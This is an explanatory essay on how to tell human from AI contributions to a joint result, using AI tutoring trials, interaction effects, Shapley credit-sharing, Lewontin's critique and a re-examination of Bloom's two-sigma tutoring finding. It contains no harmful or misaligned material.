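# Telling human from AI contributions when both produce the result

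## What counts as human work inside an AI system?

Many services sold as artificial intelligence (AI) are hybrid systems, in which software and people together produce the measured outcome. For example, a school might buy a mathematics program marketed as an "AI tutor", hire four adults to sit with the pupils while they use it, and set aside an extra half-hour a day for the sessions. If test scores have risen by summer, the seller might announce that its AI tutor raises scores, but the adults and the extra time may also have contributed.

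The software may have raised the pupils' scores a good deal if the adults did little more than unlock the laptops. But the pupils might have learned as much from four adults with worksheets, or the extra half-hour of mathematics might account for most of the rise, whoever or whatever filled the time. The rise in scores would look the same in each case. Hidden human work is work that the outcome depends on but that the public claim about a system leaves out or plays down. Some companies have concealed staff outright, but hidden human work need not involve dishonesty. For example, the seller's manual may describe the adults' duties at length while the advertisement mentions only the software.

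*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) traces research on the human work inside AI systems back to Lucy Suchman, who argued in 2007 that a machine's actions make sense only through the people who configure and repair it, and to Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who in 2019 documented the workers behind supposedly automated services. Much of this research is about the workers' pay and standing. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), for instance, argues that companies hide this work because doing so is profitable. Determining how much of a measured result depends on those workers is a narrower problem that needs different tools.

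### When people do the work

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sorted the tasks of French online pieceworkers by their place in AI production. Preparation comes before the system runs. Impersonation, in which people do the task in place of the algorithm, happens while it runs, and verification follows the output. The scheme fits a school quite well with a fourth category for work that goes on around the software but doesn't directly involve it.

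Before any pupil logs in, somebody writes the exercises, the prompts (standing instructions that steer a language model's replies) and often a worked solution for each problem. With a worked solution, the model only has to explain an answer that a teacher has already checked, instead of solving the problem first, and pupils see fewer wrong hints. Labelling training data is also human work. I'd suggest that whether any of this work should count against the software depends on who has to repeat it.

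Labels and exercises that a company paid for once come with every copy, so it is fair to credit them to the product. But if teachers at each new school must write their own solutions before the product's hints become reliable, the first school's result depends partly on work that the next school's teachers will have to repeat.

Human work takes more forms while the software is in use. Adults persuade pupils to begin, notice who has drifted off, fix a frozen screen, read a draft hint before the pupil sees it, or put the software aside and teach. Human support is the general name for what staff do around the software, and little of it need be instruction. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes tutors who sat with groups of two to five children as they used an AI reading program. A session had ten minutes of checking in, fifteen on the program and a few minutes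 of reflection at the end. The tutors encouraged the children, sorted out technical trouble and set norms for the group, but did not teach reading. In one of the two school districts, the tutors were middle-school pupils who did well in English and had a free period.

Support of this kind can raise a score by increasing effort or dosage, which is how much of a programme a person receives, usually measured in minutes of use per week. An adult who teaches or quietly corrects a wrong hint can raise the score more directly. When an adult corrects a hint, the pupil learns from the adult's answer, but the software gets the credit.

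For staff who check the AI's work or take over from it, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a distinction that affects what a school can measure. A person is a "gate" if the system cannot produce an output without them, and a "switch" if the system runs by default and the person can stop or change what it does. An adult who must approve every hint is a gate, even if they approve them all without reading, while one who watches a screen and steps in now and then is a switch. With a switch, the school can count the corrections (the times a person edits, blocks or takes over from the AI) and see how pupils fared with the other hints, though these are the ones the adult thought safe to leave alone. With a gate, the school can read the software's drafts but cannot see how pupils would fare with unapproved ones, because no pupil has ever received one.

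After a session, people review the system's work and repair its faults. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a worker who spent six months comparing a voice assistant's transcripts with the recordings and correcting the mistakes. A teacher who reads last week's chat logs and rewrites a misleading exercise does much the same job. Baum and Laux point out that such review can change only later decisions, not the one under review. In a year-long trial, it can still affect the result, because if staff repair the program's worst faults in October, the scores in May reflect the repaired version. *Patchwork*, a study of two American waste-handling sites during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that frontline workers were continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the robotics. The study uses "patchwork" to mean the human labour that makes up the difference between the promise and the performance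 of AI.

Tubaro and colleagues argue that better engineering will not end the need for human checks, because new products and new users keep creating it. Their fieldwork dates from 2017 and 2018, and today's models make fewer of the mistakes that their interviewees corrected, so the amount of checking may well have fallen for any given task. For interpreting a measured result, this forecast matters less than whether people were correcting the software's mistakes at the time. If they were, the score reflects their work as well as the software's, whatever later versions can do.

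People also do work around the software. Someone decides which pupils get a place, keeps the half-hour free even when the school play needs rehearsing, and hands out prizes for finished units. Choosing the pupils can raise the average without anyone learning more, because stronger or keener children were admitted. Protected time affects how much pupils use the program. The provider of the reading program in Robinson and colleagues' trials says pupils typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week or more, and pupils can easily get less than that on a loose timetable. Prizes make pupils work harder, and would probably do so with a textbook too.

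### How to measure an effect

Suppose that the pupils in the AI tutor sessions average 100 points on a mathematics test in September and 112 in May. Some of that rise would have happened without the sessions, because children learn some mathematics in any school year. To measure how much, the school needs a control group of similar pupils who go without the sessions. The most reliable way to form one is random assignment. The school draws lots among 200 pupils, gives 100 of them the sessions and leaves the other 100 with ordinary lessons. Chance then spreads quick, keen and well-rested pupils about evenly over both groups. If the control pupils go from 100 to 106, the effect of the sessions is 6 points.

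Six points on one test may mean far more than six on another. Researchers therefore calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the school's effect size is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3 SD.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size corresponds to a change in percentile rank. An effect of 0.1 SD would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 54th, 0.3 SD to the 62nd, and 2 SD to the 98th. Large trials that use broad standard tests usually find effects of 0.1 SD or less, so 0.3 is a strong result and 2 would be astonishing.

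Not every pupil with a place will use it. Suppose only 50 of the 100 pupils in the session group ever work seriously with the software. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a programme, whether or not the pupil used it, so the 6 points above compare everyone who drew a place with everyone who did not. This may seem to undervalue the software somewhat, since it can hardly help a child who never opens it.

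The obvious alternative, comparing users with non-users, is worse. Suppose the 50 users average 120 in May and the 50 non-users average 104, a gap of 16 points. Keen pupils are more likely to log in, and they tend to score better anyway. If the users would have reached 108 without the sessions, and the non-users gained nothing from them, then the sessions raised the users' average by 12 points. The other 4 points are a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because different people got in, stayed or chose to take part.

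The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, generally prefers intention-to-treat estimates in its handbook. It marks down a trial if the researchers drop pupils for taking part too little. Its rules allow volunteers if the researchers recruit them before randomly assigning them to groups.

Even with random assignment, the school can't tell how much each change contributed to the 6 points. The session group got the software, the adults and the extra half-hour, while the control group got none of them, so a simple comparison measures only the joint effect of this bundle of changes. Doubling the number of pupils would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't separate the effects of the individual changes.

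The What Works Clearinghouse rejects a finding if some feature is present for everyone in one group and absent for everyone in the other, unless the feature is part of what the study is testing. For example, if every teacher in the programme group has a doctorate and no teacher in the control group does, it rejects the finding unless the programme requires a doctorate. By the same reasoning, the school's trial is a sound test of "software with four adults and a protected half-hour" but not of "software" alone, even though the data are the same.

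### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Our AI tutor raises scores" can mean that the whole service works, that the AI adds something to it, or that the AI would work alone. Each reading calls for its own comparison:

| Claim | Who gets the service or software | Whom to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service works | Pupils with the software, the adults and the half-hour | Pupils with ordinary lessons |
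| The AI adds something | Pupils with the software, the adults and the half-hour | Pupils with the same adults and half-hour, but no AI |
| The AI would work alone | Pupils with the software but without the added human support | Pupils with neither |

The school has made only the comparison in the top row. Researchers can call the condition in which pupils use the software without the added human support "AI-only", but it still includes human work, because people wrote the exercises and the pupils still have their ordinary class teacher.

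Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If the four adults are good tutors, the service may work even if the AI adds nothing. If pupils open the program only when an adult is in the room, the AI may add a lot to the service but achieve nothing by itself. Conversely, software that helps a child who has nobody to ask may add nothing for a child with a good tutor, because the tutor would have given the same explanation. It may therefore be impossible to say what percentage of the 6 points is due to the AI.

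Which claim matters depends on the decision. A neighbouring school that plans to copy the whole arrangement, including the adults, only needs evidence that the whole service works. A head teacher choosing between renewing the licence and hiring a fifth adult needs to know what the AI adds. A ministry that plans to give the software to a million children without extra staff is assuming that it works alone, and the school's 0.3 SD result is weak evidence for that. People are mostly tempted to overstate the evidence in this last way, because copying software costs much less than hiring adults.

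Similarly, a service in which people supervise an AI may have a clean safety record because the AI rarely makes mistakes or because the people catch them. The record alone does not show what would happen without the supervisors.

### Why education is a useful place to look

Schools already give standard tests, so researchers can judge a product by tests its seller did not write. Pupils are grouped into classes and year groups, which makes random assignment practical, and education researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials. Schools have also used teaching software alongside teachers for decades, with very different staffing. One school might provide a trained tutor for every few pupils and another a room of computers with a single supervisor. These differences give researchers a chance to study how results vary with staffing when the software is the same.

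There is less evidence on the newest tools, but it is growing fast. The SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from a Stanford research group, counted 52 papers by November 2026 that estimate the effects of AI in primary and secondary schools, up from 20 in its March edition. Walker, Fesler and colleagues explain that the update covers papers published between October 2025 and June 2026 and concentrates on generative AI. Five of the new studies tested tools for pupils in American schools, where the March edition had found none. On many questions about staffing, the older research on tutoring and teaching software still provides more evidence.

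Schools are a less useful guide to systems whose failures are rare but disastrous. A wrong hint wastes a few minutes of a pupil's time, and a term of wrong hints will show up in the next test. But a supervised car or medical system can run for a year without encountering the one situation that requires its supervisor.

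## Can a joint result be split into a human share and an AI share?

Suppose an education authority wants to know what a tutoring program and its added staff each contribute to pupils' test scores. It draws lots to decide which pupils get the software, then draws lots again to decide which get the staff, so that some pupils have both, some have one and some have neither. All of them also have ordinary lessons. These are invented average scores at the end of the year:

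| | No added staff | Added staff |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 50 | 60 |
| Software | 52 | 70 |

The software raises the average score by 2 points for pupils without added staff (from 50 to 52) and by 10 points for pupils with added staff (from 60 to 70). The added staff raise it by 10 points without the software and by 18 with it. Pupils who get both score 20 points more on average than pupils who get neither.

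The gains from software alone and staff alone add up to only 12 points, which leaves 8 of the 20 unexplained. These 8 points are the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one component depends on whether the other is present:

70 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 8

Perhaps the staff got pupils to open the program, or perhaps the program kept most pupils busy while the staff helped those who were stuck. The authority can't tell from the scores. It can still act on them, because each decision calls for its own comparison:

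| Decision | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the software and hire nobody | 52 − 50 | 2 |
| Add the software to existing staff | 70 − 60 | 10 |
| Hire staff to go with existing software | 70 − 52 | 18 |
| Buy the whole package | 70 − 50 | 20 |

The seller could truthfully say that half of the 20-point gain would vanish without the software, and the staff could truthfully say that nine-tenths of it would vanish without them. These claims add up to 140% of the gain because both count the interaction.

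### Sharing out the credit

Sometimes people need shares that add up to 100%, for instance to divide a bonus. The usual method is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It averages what each contributor would add across every order in which they could have joined. The software adds 2 points if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is 6. The staff add 10 or 18, so their share is 14. With two contributors, each gets its separate gain plus half the interaction.

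In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) restate the four fairness rules behind the method. The shares must add up to the total, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. Contributors who always add the same amount get the same share. A contributor's credit for two results combined must equal the sum of their credits for each. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four rules. The even split of the 8 points follows from these rules and would be the same however the pupils had learned.

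That makes the Shapley value a convention for sharing credit, and a poor guide to what happens if a school drops one of the parts. Three quite different sets of scores give the software the same share:

| Neither | Staff only | Software only | Both | Software adds to staff | Software's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 52 | 70 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 64 | 56 | 70 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 70 | 62 | 70 | 0 | 6 |

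In the top row, a school that already has staff would lose 10 points by cancelling the software, while in the bottom row it would lose nothing. The software's share is 6 out of 20 in both rows, so the school could not work out its loss from the share alone.

Paying people by such shares can also reward the wrong choice. Suppose the vendor could redesign its program so that pupils who used it scored 64 with or without staff. The software would then add 14 points if it came first and 4 if it came last, so its share would rise from 6 to 9, while the pupils' gain would fall from 20 to 14. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that under any rule that keeps the requirements about the total and about non-contributors, along with a weaker form of the one about combined results, there are cases in which the creator earns most from the version that does the least good. That version may be worth an arbitrarily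 small fraction of the best one.

### Bricks and mortar

The biologist Richard Lewontin raised the more basic objection that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of a single result belongs to each. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), he points out that if two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man mixes mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense.

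Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, at a time when the psychologist Arthur Jensen and others were using the heritability of IQ to argue about what schooling could achieve. Their method, analysis of variance, avoids the problem of the wall by instead measuring how much of the *variation* across a population goes with differences in each cause. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on the particular mix of cases in the population, so it describes that population and predicts little about any other.

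The authority's scores show how large this problem can be. Suppose the four averages above hold exactly in two districts, and the software is used by half the schools with added staff and half of those without. In the first district, nine schools in ten have added staff, and the software accounts for about 53% of the variation between schools. In the second, only one in ten has added staff, and the software accounts for about 9%. Yet the software would have the same effect on a given school in either district. The interaction accounts for less than 7% of the variation in both districts, even though it raises the software's benefit from 2 points to 10. If every school had added staff, the staff would account for none of the variation, but dismissing them would still lower the average score of schools with the software by 18 points.

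Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects simply add. If the pupils with both had scored 62 instead of 70, the software would add 2 points and the staff 10, whichever was added first. Those shares would also predict how many points a school would lose by dropping either one. He warns that researchers often assume that effects add because it seems simplest, or because the interaction looked small in the one population they studied.

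I think the argument shows that we can't divide a joint result into shares, but we can still measure the effect of each contributor. For example, we can find out what happens to the wall when the man who mixes the mortar stays at home, even though we can't say what fraction of it is due to him. Lewontin himself wanted geneticists to study the "norm of reaction", which lists the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The authority's table of four scores does the same on a small scale. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, adds that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population, even where it makes no sense to credit either factor with a share of the result in a single case.

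### Which staff, and which software?

The four scores are less definite than they look, because "added staff" might mean trained tutors or someone who only unlocks the laptops. Epidemiologists use the term "compound treatment" for a treatment that can be carried out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (Hernán and VanderWeele, 2011) gives the example of "prevention of obesity". The effect of such a treatment depends on the mix of versions that people in the study received. If nobody knows the mix, the effect in another population can be unpredictable.

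For example, the average of 70 might come from schools with trained tutors, where pupils scored 76, and an equal number with room supervisors, where they scored 64. A district that hires only supervisors should then expect a gain of 14 points over having neither, not 20. The district can't predict this smaller gain if the published result is labeled only "with staff support".

The 20-point average can still be meaningful. In a companion paper, *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011), VanderWeele and Hernán consider surgery by surgeons of differing skill. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs the average effect across all of them, and so does a health service, since the best surgeon can't do every operation. A trial can measure this average without recording who operated on whom, as long as the claim is about the existing way of assigning surgeons. VanderWeele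 and Hernán also point out that the control can have versions, and that a rarely used one might beat every version of the treatment, even when the treatment is better on average. In a school, ordinary lessons in very small groups might be such a version.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) objects to the demand that a causal claim name a specific intervention, because researchers could then no longer call states such as obesity or high blood pressure causes. This is a serious problem for the study of disease, but it matters much less to a school buying a service, which has to choose particular people and a particular product anyway.

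Even a description of the staff's qualifications may leave out an important skill. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises work by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated separately how well people solved problems alone and with an AI, and found that these were distinct abilities. Skill at working out what others know and think predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. A district that recruits the best mathematicians may therefore fail to reproduce a result that depended on another skill. The software can also change, and if a vendor replaces its language model during a year-long trial, the trial covers at least two versions.

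### When the combination does worse

An interaction can also be negative. In the bottom row of the Shapley table, the staff alone add 20 points and the software alone adds 12, but together they add only 20, so the interaction is −12. Using both does no harm here, because their contributions overlap. It is more troubling when the combination scores below one of its parts.

This seems to have happened in a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes. Among the 50 physicians in the trial, those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% on written cases. Those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

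The trial has no "neither" group, since without a physician or a model there is no diagnosis to score. Most studies compare the combination only with people working alone. A stricter test compares it with whichever of the two does better alone, and researchers call the result synergy if the combination does better still. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 SD, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 SD. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 SD on average, but when the AI was stronger, it fell short by 0.54 SD.

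One experiment in their review shows both patterns. It used the same design for two tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in each. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

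Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because few of the experiments used generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search the literature and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, with much the same pattern of results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 SD, but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35 SD, or by 0.20 SD without the outlying experiments. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on what the AI would have done by itself. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those now on sale.

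Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse how adding a person to a strong AI can lower accuracy. The combination beats both partners only if they correct enough of each other's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person will then be right in about 7 of the AI's 10 failures, and wrong in about 27 of the cases that the AI gets right. If the person knew exactly when to overrule the AI, the total could rise to 97. But if they catch 3 of its errors and wrongly overrule it 5 times, the total falls to 88. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a pattern they call a "dominance trap", in which people facing a much stronger AI correct it less, so the combination loses the benefit of their knowledge.

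People may perform differently with an AI after months of practice than they do in a short experiment. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback, and these conditions tended to show slightly positive synergy (0.12 SD, against −0.17 SD without feedback). The estimates are uncertain, and no study varied the feedback experimentally. Still, a tutor who works with the same program all year has far more chance to learn when its hints are wrong than participants in a single session do.

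I would not use either average to predict the result of a tutoring service. In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, a person and an AI attempted the same decision and the person made the final choice, whereas school staff often do work that the software can't, such as getting a reluctant child to start. In the 2026 update, combinations in which people and AI divided the work tended to perform better. But the experiments differed in many other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the reason.

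### When the package effect is enough

A school that copies the whole arrangement needs to know only the package effect, provided that it matches the trial. It must have neither part yet, teach similar pupils, employ the same kind of staff and pay the same price. A school that already has the staff starts at 60 and can gain only 10.

Expansion can also make a programme differ from its pilot. A pilot in ten schools can recruit unusually good tutors, but a programme in a thousand schools has to hire many more people. If the average tutor is less skilled, the pilot's 20 points may no longer apply, even with the same software and job title.

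Cost is another reason to measure the software and the staff separately as well as together. Suppose the software costs $100 per pupil and the staff cost $400. The package then costs $25 for each point gained. A school that already has the staff pays only $10 a point to add the software, but a school that buys the software and hires nobody pays $50 a point. With the scores in the bottom row of the Shapley table, the staff alone would add 20 points for $400, the same gain the package gives for $500, so a buyer who knew only the package effect would keep paying for software that added nothing.

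## How much of the famous tutoring effect came from tutoring?

The best-known figure in tutoring research is the combined effect of several changes, though people often credit it to tutoring alone. In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that pupils with a personal tutor score two standard deviations, or sigmas, above pupils in an ordinary class. The "problem" was that no school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom wanted researchers to find cheaper methods that worked as well.

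Developers of teaching software took up the challenge. In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University claimed that computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem", as Paul von Hippel (2024) recounts in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. In 2023 Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, promoted his new AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution". No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* sets out the usual reasoning that one-to-one tutoring works best, there will never be enough human tutors, and technology could therefore bring the two-sigma gain to everyone. This reasoning holds only if the gain came from something the technology can copy.

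Bloom's figure of 2.00 SD for tutoring came from experiments that two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, ran for their dissertations. His famous graph is a hand-drawn sketch of what a gain of that size would look like. He said he had adapted his table of effects from a summary by Herb Walberg, but Walberg put the effect of tutoring at 0.40 SD. Bloom kept that number under the narrower label "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring" and placed the 2.00 figure at the top of the table.

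### The two dissertations

Anania and Burke ran six small experiments, with a couple of hundred pupils in total, and randomly assigned each pupil to one of three kinds of teaching. Some had ordinary class lessons. Others had class lessons with mastery learning, in which pupils take a quiz at the end of each unit. Those who miss the pass mark get help with their mistakes and then take a new quiz. The rest learned from a tutor instead of in a class, and the tutor also used mastery learning.

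The fourth- and fifth-graders studied probability and the eighth-graders studied cartography, because these topics were new to them. According to No More Marking, whose critique draws on one of the dissertations, the course was eleven 40-minute lessons over three weeks, and the pupils took a test on the material straight afterwards. On average, the tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes. Von Hippel expected weak student work when he read both dissertations, but he thought the experiments were well designed.

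In five of the six experiments, each tutor taught three pupils at a time, according to a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn quoted on the blog Isegoria. The single one-to-one experiment had an effect of 1.95 SD, about the same as the others. This suggests that a tutor's undivided attention was not essential, although the experiments involved different pupils. The tutors were undergraduates studying education, not the experts some readers have imagined, and Burke's had a week of training.

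### Taking the two sigmas apart

Pupils who had mastery learning in class, without tutors, scored about 1.1 SD above pupils in ordinary classes. Von Hippel subtracts this from 2.0 and credits the remaining 0.9 to tutoring. Other researchers get slightly different numbers from the same dissertations. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) attributes 1.2 to mastery learning and 0.8 to tutoring. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) uses the actual averages, 1.06 for mastery learning and 1.91 for the whole package. That leaves 0.85 for tutoring. By all three counts, mastery learning without tutors produced more than half of the effect.

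The subtraction assumes that the two effects simply add, as Olney and colleagues point out. Checking this would take a fourth group of pupils, with tutors but without the mastery routine, and neither Anania nor Burke had one:

| | Class teacher | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mastery routine | 0 | not tested |
| With the mastery routine | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The 0.9 is therefore what tutors added for pupils who also had the mastery routine. If tutors without the routine would have raised scores by only 0.4, the interaction would be 2.0 − 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.5, so 0.5 of the tutors' 0.9 would have depended on the quizzes.

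Bloom, by contrast, wrote that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". If so, the missing number would be close to 2.0 and tutored pupils would hardly have needed the routine. Anania's results are hard to reconcile with this. Her tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. Some improvement is normal on a second attempt, but a 30-point rise suggests that they still had plenty to correct.

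The 1.1 also has more than one cause, because correction and retesting take time. Burke reported that tutored pupils got about an hour more instruction a week than the ordinary classes. That is about 40% more if his course had the timetable described above, with roughly two and a half hours of lessons a week. The mastery classes also needed time for correction and retesting, so their advantage combines the effects of the quizzes, the correction and the extra teaching time.

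Robert Slavin, an education researcher, thought this extra time was a serious flaw. In *Outcome-Based Education Is Not Mastery Learning* (Slavin, 1994), he objects that Bloom relied on brief studies in which pupils who failed the first test got substantial additional time, tutoring or both. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem* recounts the dispute. Slavin found seven longer classroom studies that gave both groups equal teaching time and tested more than the specific content of the mastery lessons, and their median effect was about zero. Bloom replied that mastery learning needs the extra time to work. These positions are compatible, because Bloom was defending mastery learning with the extra time included, while Slavin wanted to know what it adds without that time. Slavin's question matters to a school with a full timetable, which must take the extra time from something else.

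The 0.9 for tutoring has several possible sources too. One is that the tutors were trained to give useful feedback, ask leading questions, summarise often and praise progress, and the class teachers were not. Anania and Burke could have measured the effect of this training by giving it to some of the class teachers. In other studies, trained tutors have done only slightly better than untrained ones (0.41 SD against 0.36), but von Hippel thinks the training in Anania and Burke's experiments may have been exceptional.

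Tutored pupils may also have faced a higher pass mark. VanLehn says they had to score 90% on the quizzes, while pupils in the mastery classes needed only 80%. He thinks this alone could explain the tutors' advantage. Olney and colleagues accept that the pass marks differed but cite a meta-analysis in which raising the mark from 80% to 90% made almost no difference. Von Hippel, however, reports a mark of 80% in Anania's study and 90% in Burke's. If he is right, the marks differed between the two dissertations and can't explain why tutored pupils did better within each.

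Finally, the tutors replaced the class teacher, whereas most tutoring programmes supplement ordinary lessons. An early meta-analysis found that tutoring was about 50% more effective as a replacement than as a supplement. So the mastery classes can't show how much of the 0.9 a school would get by adding a few tutoring sessions to its normal week.

### What tutoring achieves in other studies

That meta-analysis, which Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik published in 1982, covered 65 studies of tutoring. Its average effect was 0.33 SD according to von Hippel and 0.40 according to Kulik and Fletcher. Only one study reported a two-sigma effect, and it had just 32 pupils. The average effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers wrote, but 0.27 on broader standardised tests.

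Von Hippel notes that 0.84 is close to the 0.9 left over in Bloom's data. This gives the simple subtraction only a little support. The tutors in the 1982 review were schoolchildren, as the later review *Cross-Age Tutoring* points out, while Bloom's were trained undergraduates who replaced the class teacher, so the match may be a coincidence.

The gap between 0.84 and 0.27 matters more for anyone who hopes to repeat Bloom's result. Pupils who start a topic from nothing can make a large gain in three weeks on a test of exactly that topic. A standardised mathematics test covers years of learning, so three weeks of any teaching will barely change a pupil's score.

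The choice of test can even change whether tutoring or mastery learning looks more important. Nintil reports that in a 1990 meta-analysis, mastery learning raised scores by about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or experimenters, but by only 0.08 SD on standardised tests. Tutoring averaged 0.27 SD on standardised tests in the 1982 review. So although mastery learning produced the larger share of the gain in Bloom's data, tutoring might well do so on a state examination.

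More recent averages are similar to the early ones. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, a working paper (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020), found an average effect of 0.37 SD across 96 studies, none of which reached two sigma. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), reports an average of 0.29 SD across 89 randomised trials. The working paper defines tutoring as a supplement to class lessons and lists extra teaching time among the reasons it may work. These averages therefore reflect a different combination of changes to teaching from the one Bloom measured.

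The bundles also vary widely between programmes, as two services in Chicago show. Between 2008 and 2012, four school districts bought private tutoring that gave pupils about half an hour a week on average. In an evaluation, it had a positive effect only in Chicago, of 0.06 SD. Saga Education later worked in some of the city's most disadvantaged high schools. It gave its tutors 100 hours of training, assigned two pupils to each and scheduled the sessions as a daily 45-minute class that ended with a quiz. Its pupils gained 0.16 to 0.37 SD in mathematics.

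### Why large programmes achieve less

Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, pooled 265 randomised trials of tutoring by people and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among American programmes judged by standardised tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those serving 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those serving 1,000 or more. These effects are between a third and a half of the full average, but still respectable for programmes of this size. The 0.16 figure is imprecise because few trials have been so large.

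Most of the decline is associated with programme size. Across the full sample, the average effect was 0.55 SD in programmes for fewer than 100 pupils and 0.14 SD in those for 1,000 or more. Excluding researcher-designed tests lowered the overall average by only 0.07 SD, and excluding studies from other countries lowered it by 0.03 SD.

Non-randomised evaluations of the tutoring that followed the COVID-19 school closures found even smaller effects. Across eight American districts, tutoring and small-group teaching for more than 12,000 pupils had average effects of 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 in reading, and neither was clearly different from zero. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised the scores of younger pupils by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 in English, and had no effect on those aged about 14 to 16.

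Kraft and colleagues consider several explanations, which could all be partly true. Some of the decline may come from the research itself. Small trials with disappointing results may never reach a journal. Peer-reviewed studies did report larger effects than the others (0.45 SD against 0.22), but statistical checks for missing studies found little sign of a problem. Small programmes may also select pupils with very similar scores, which inflates the effect size. A gain of 6 points is 0.3 SD if the standard deviation is 20 points, but 0.5 SD if it is 12.

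Large programmes are also less likely to provide one-to-one tutoring. Those with more than 1,000 pupils gave 27 hours of tutoring on average, compared with 39 hours in programmes with 100 to 399 pupils. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for features like these, along with the tests and other details of the studies, the link between programme size and effect weakened by about 30%.

Small programmes also had larger proportions of poor pupils, pupils still learning English and pupils with special needs than large programmes did. If tutoring helps these groups most, the average benefit will fall as a programme expands to include other pupils.

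Much of the remaining decline may be due to how the tutoring was carried out, which most trials did not measure. In the American districts above, fewer pupils took part than planned, and for less time. District leaders reported trouble finding staff and getting pupils to attend.

Larger programmes lost less of the effect when they combined several recommended features: in-person sessions during the school day, at least three sessions a week, no more than three pupils per tutor, a set curriculum and at least 15 hours in total. Among programmes with all these features, the average effect was 18% lower in those with 100 to 399 pupils than in those with fewer than 100, compared with a 42% drop across all programmes. No single feature limited the drop as much. Many of these features involve timetabling and supervision, which a school would still have to arrange if software replaced the tutor.

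Even the 0.42 average includes effects of things other than tutoring. Kraft and colleagues tried to isolate tutoring where they could, but also included trials of broader reforms in which tutoring was a key element.

### Measuring an AI tutor against "two sigma"

Suppose a company tests its AI tutor for three weeks on a topic that is new to the pupils. The program sets a quiz after each unit, explains the mistakes and sets another quiz, and the pupils get an extra hour a week for this. They finish 1 SD above an ordinary class, and the company announces that its AI is halfway to matching Bloom's tutors. But class teachers in Bloom's experiments raised results by 1.1 SD with much the same routine and no tutors. To find out what the AI added, the company would need a control class with paper quizzes, a teacher's corrections and the same extra hour.

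Von Hippel observes that tutoring software uses feedback and retesting even more than it uses Bloom's ideas about tutoring, and a computer can mark a quiz very cheaply. A product that delivers mastery learning at low cost could still be worth buying, even if it does nothing else that a tutor does.

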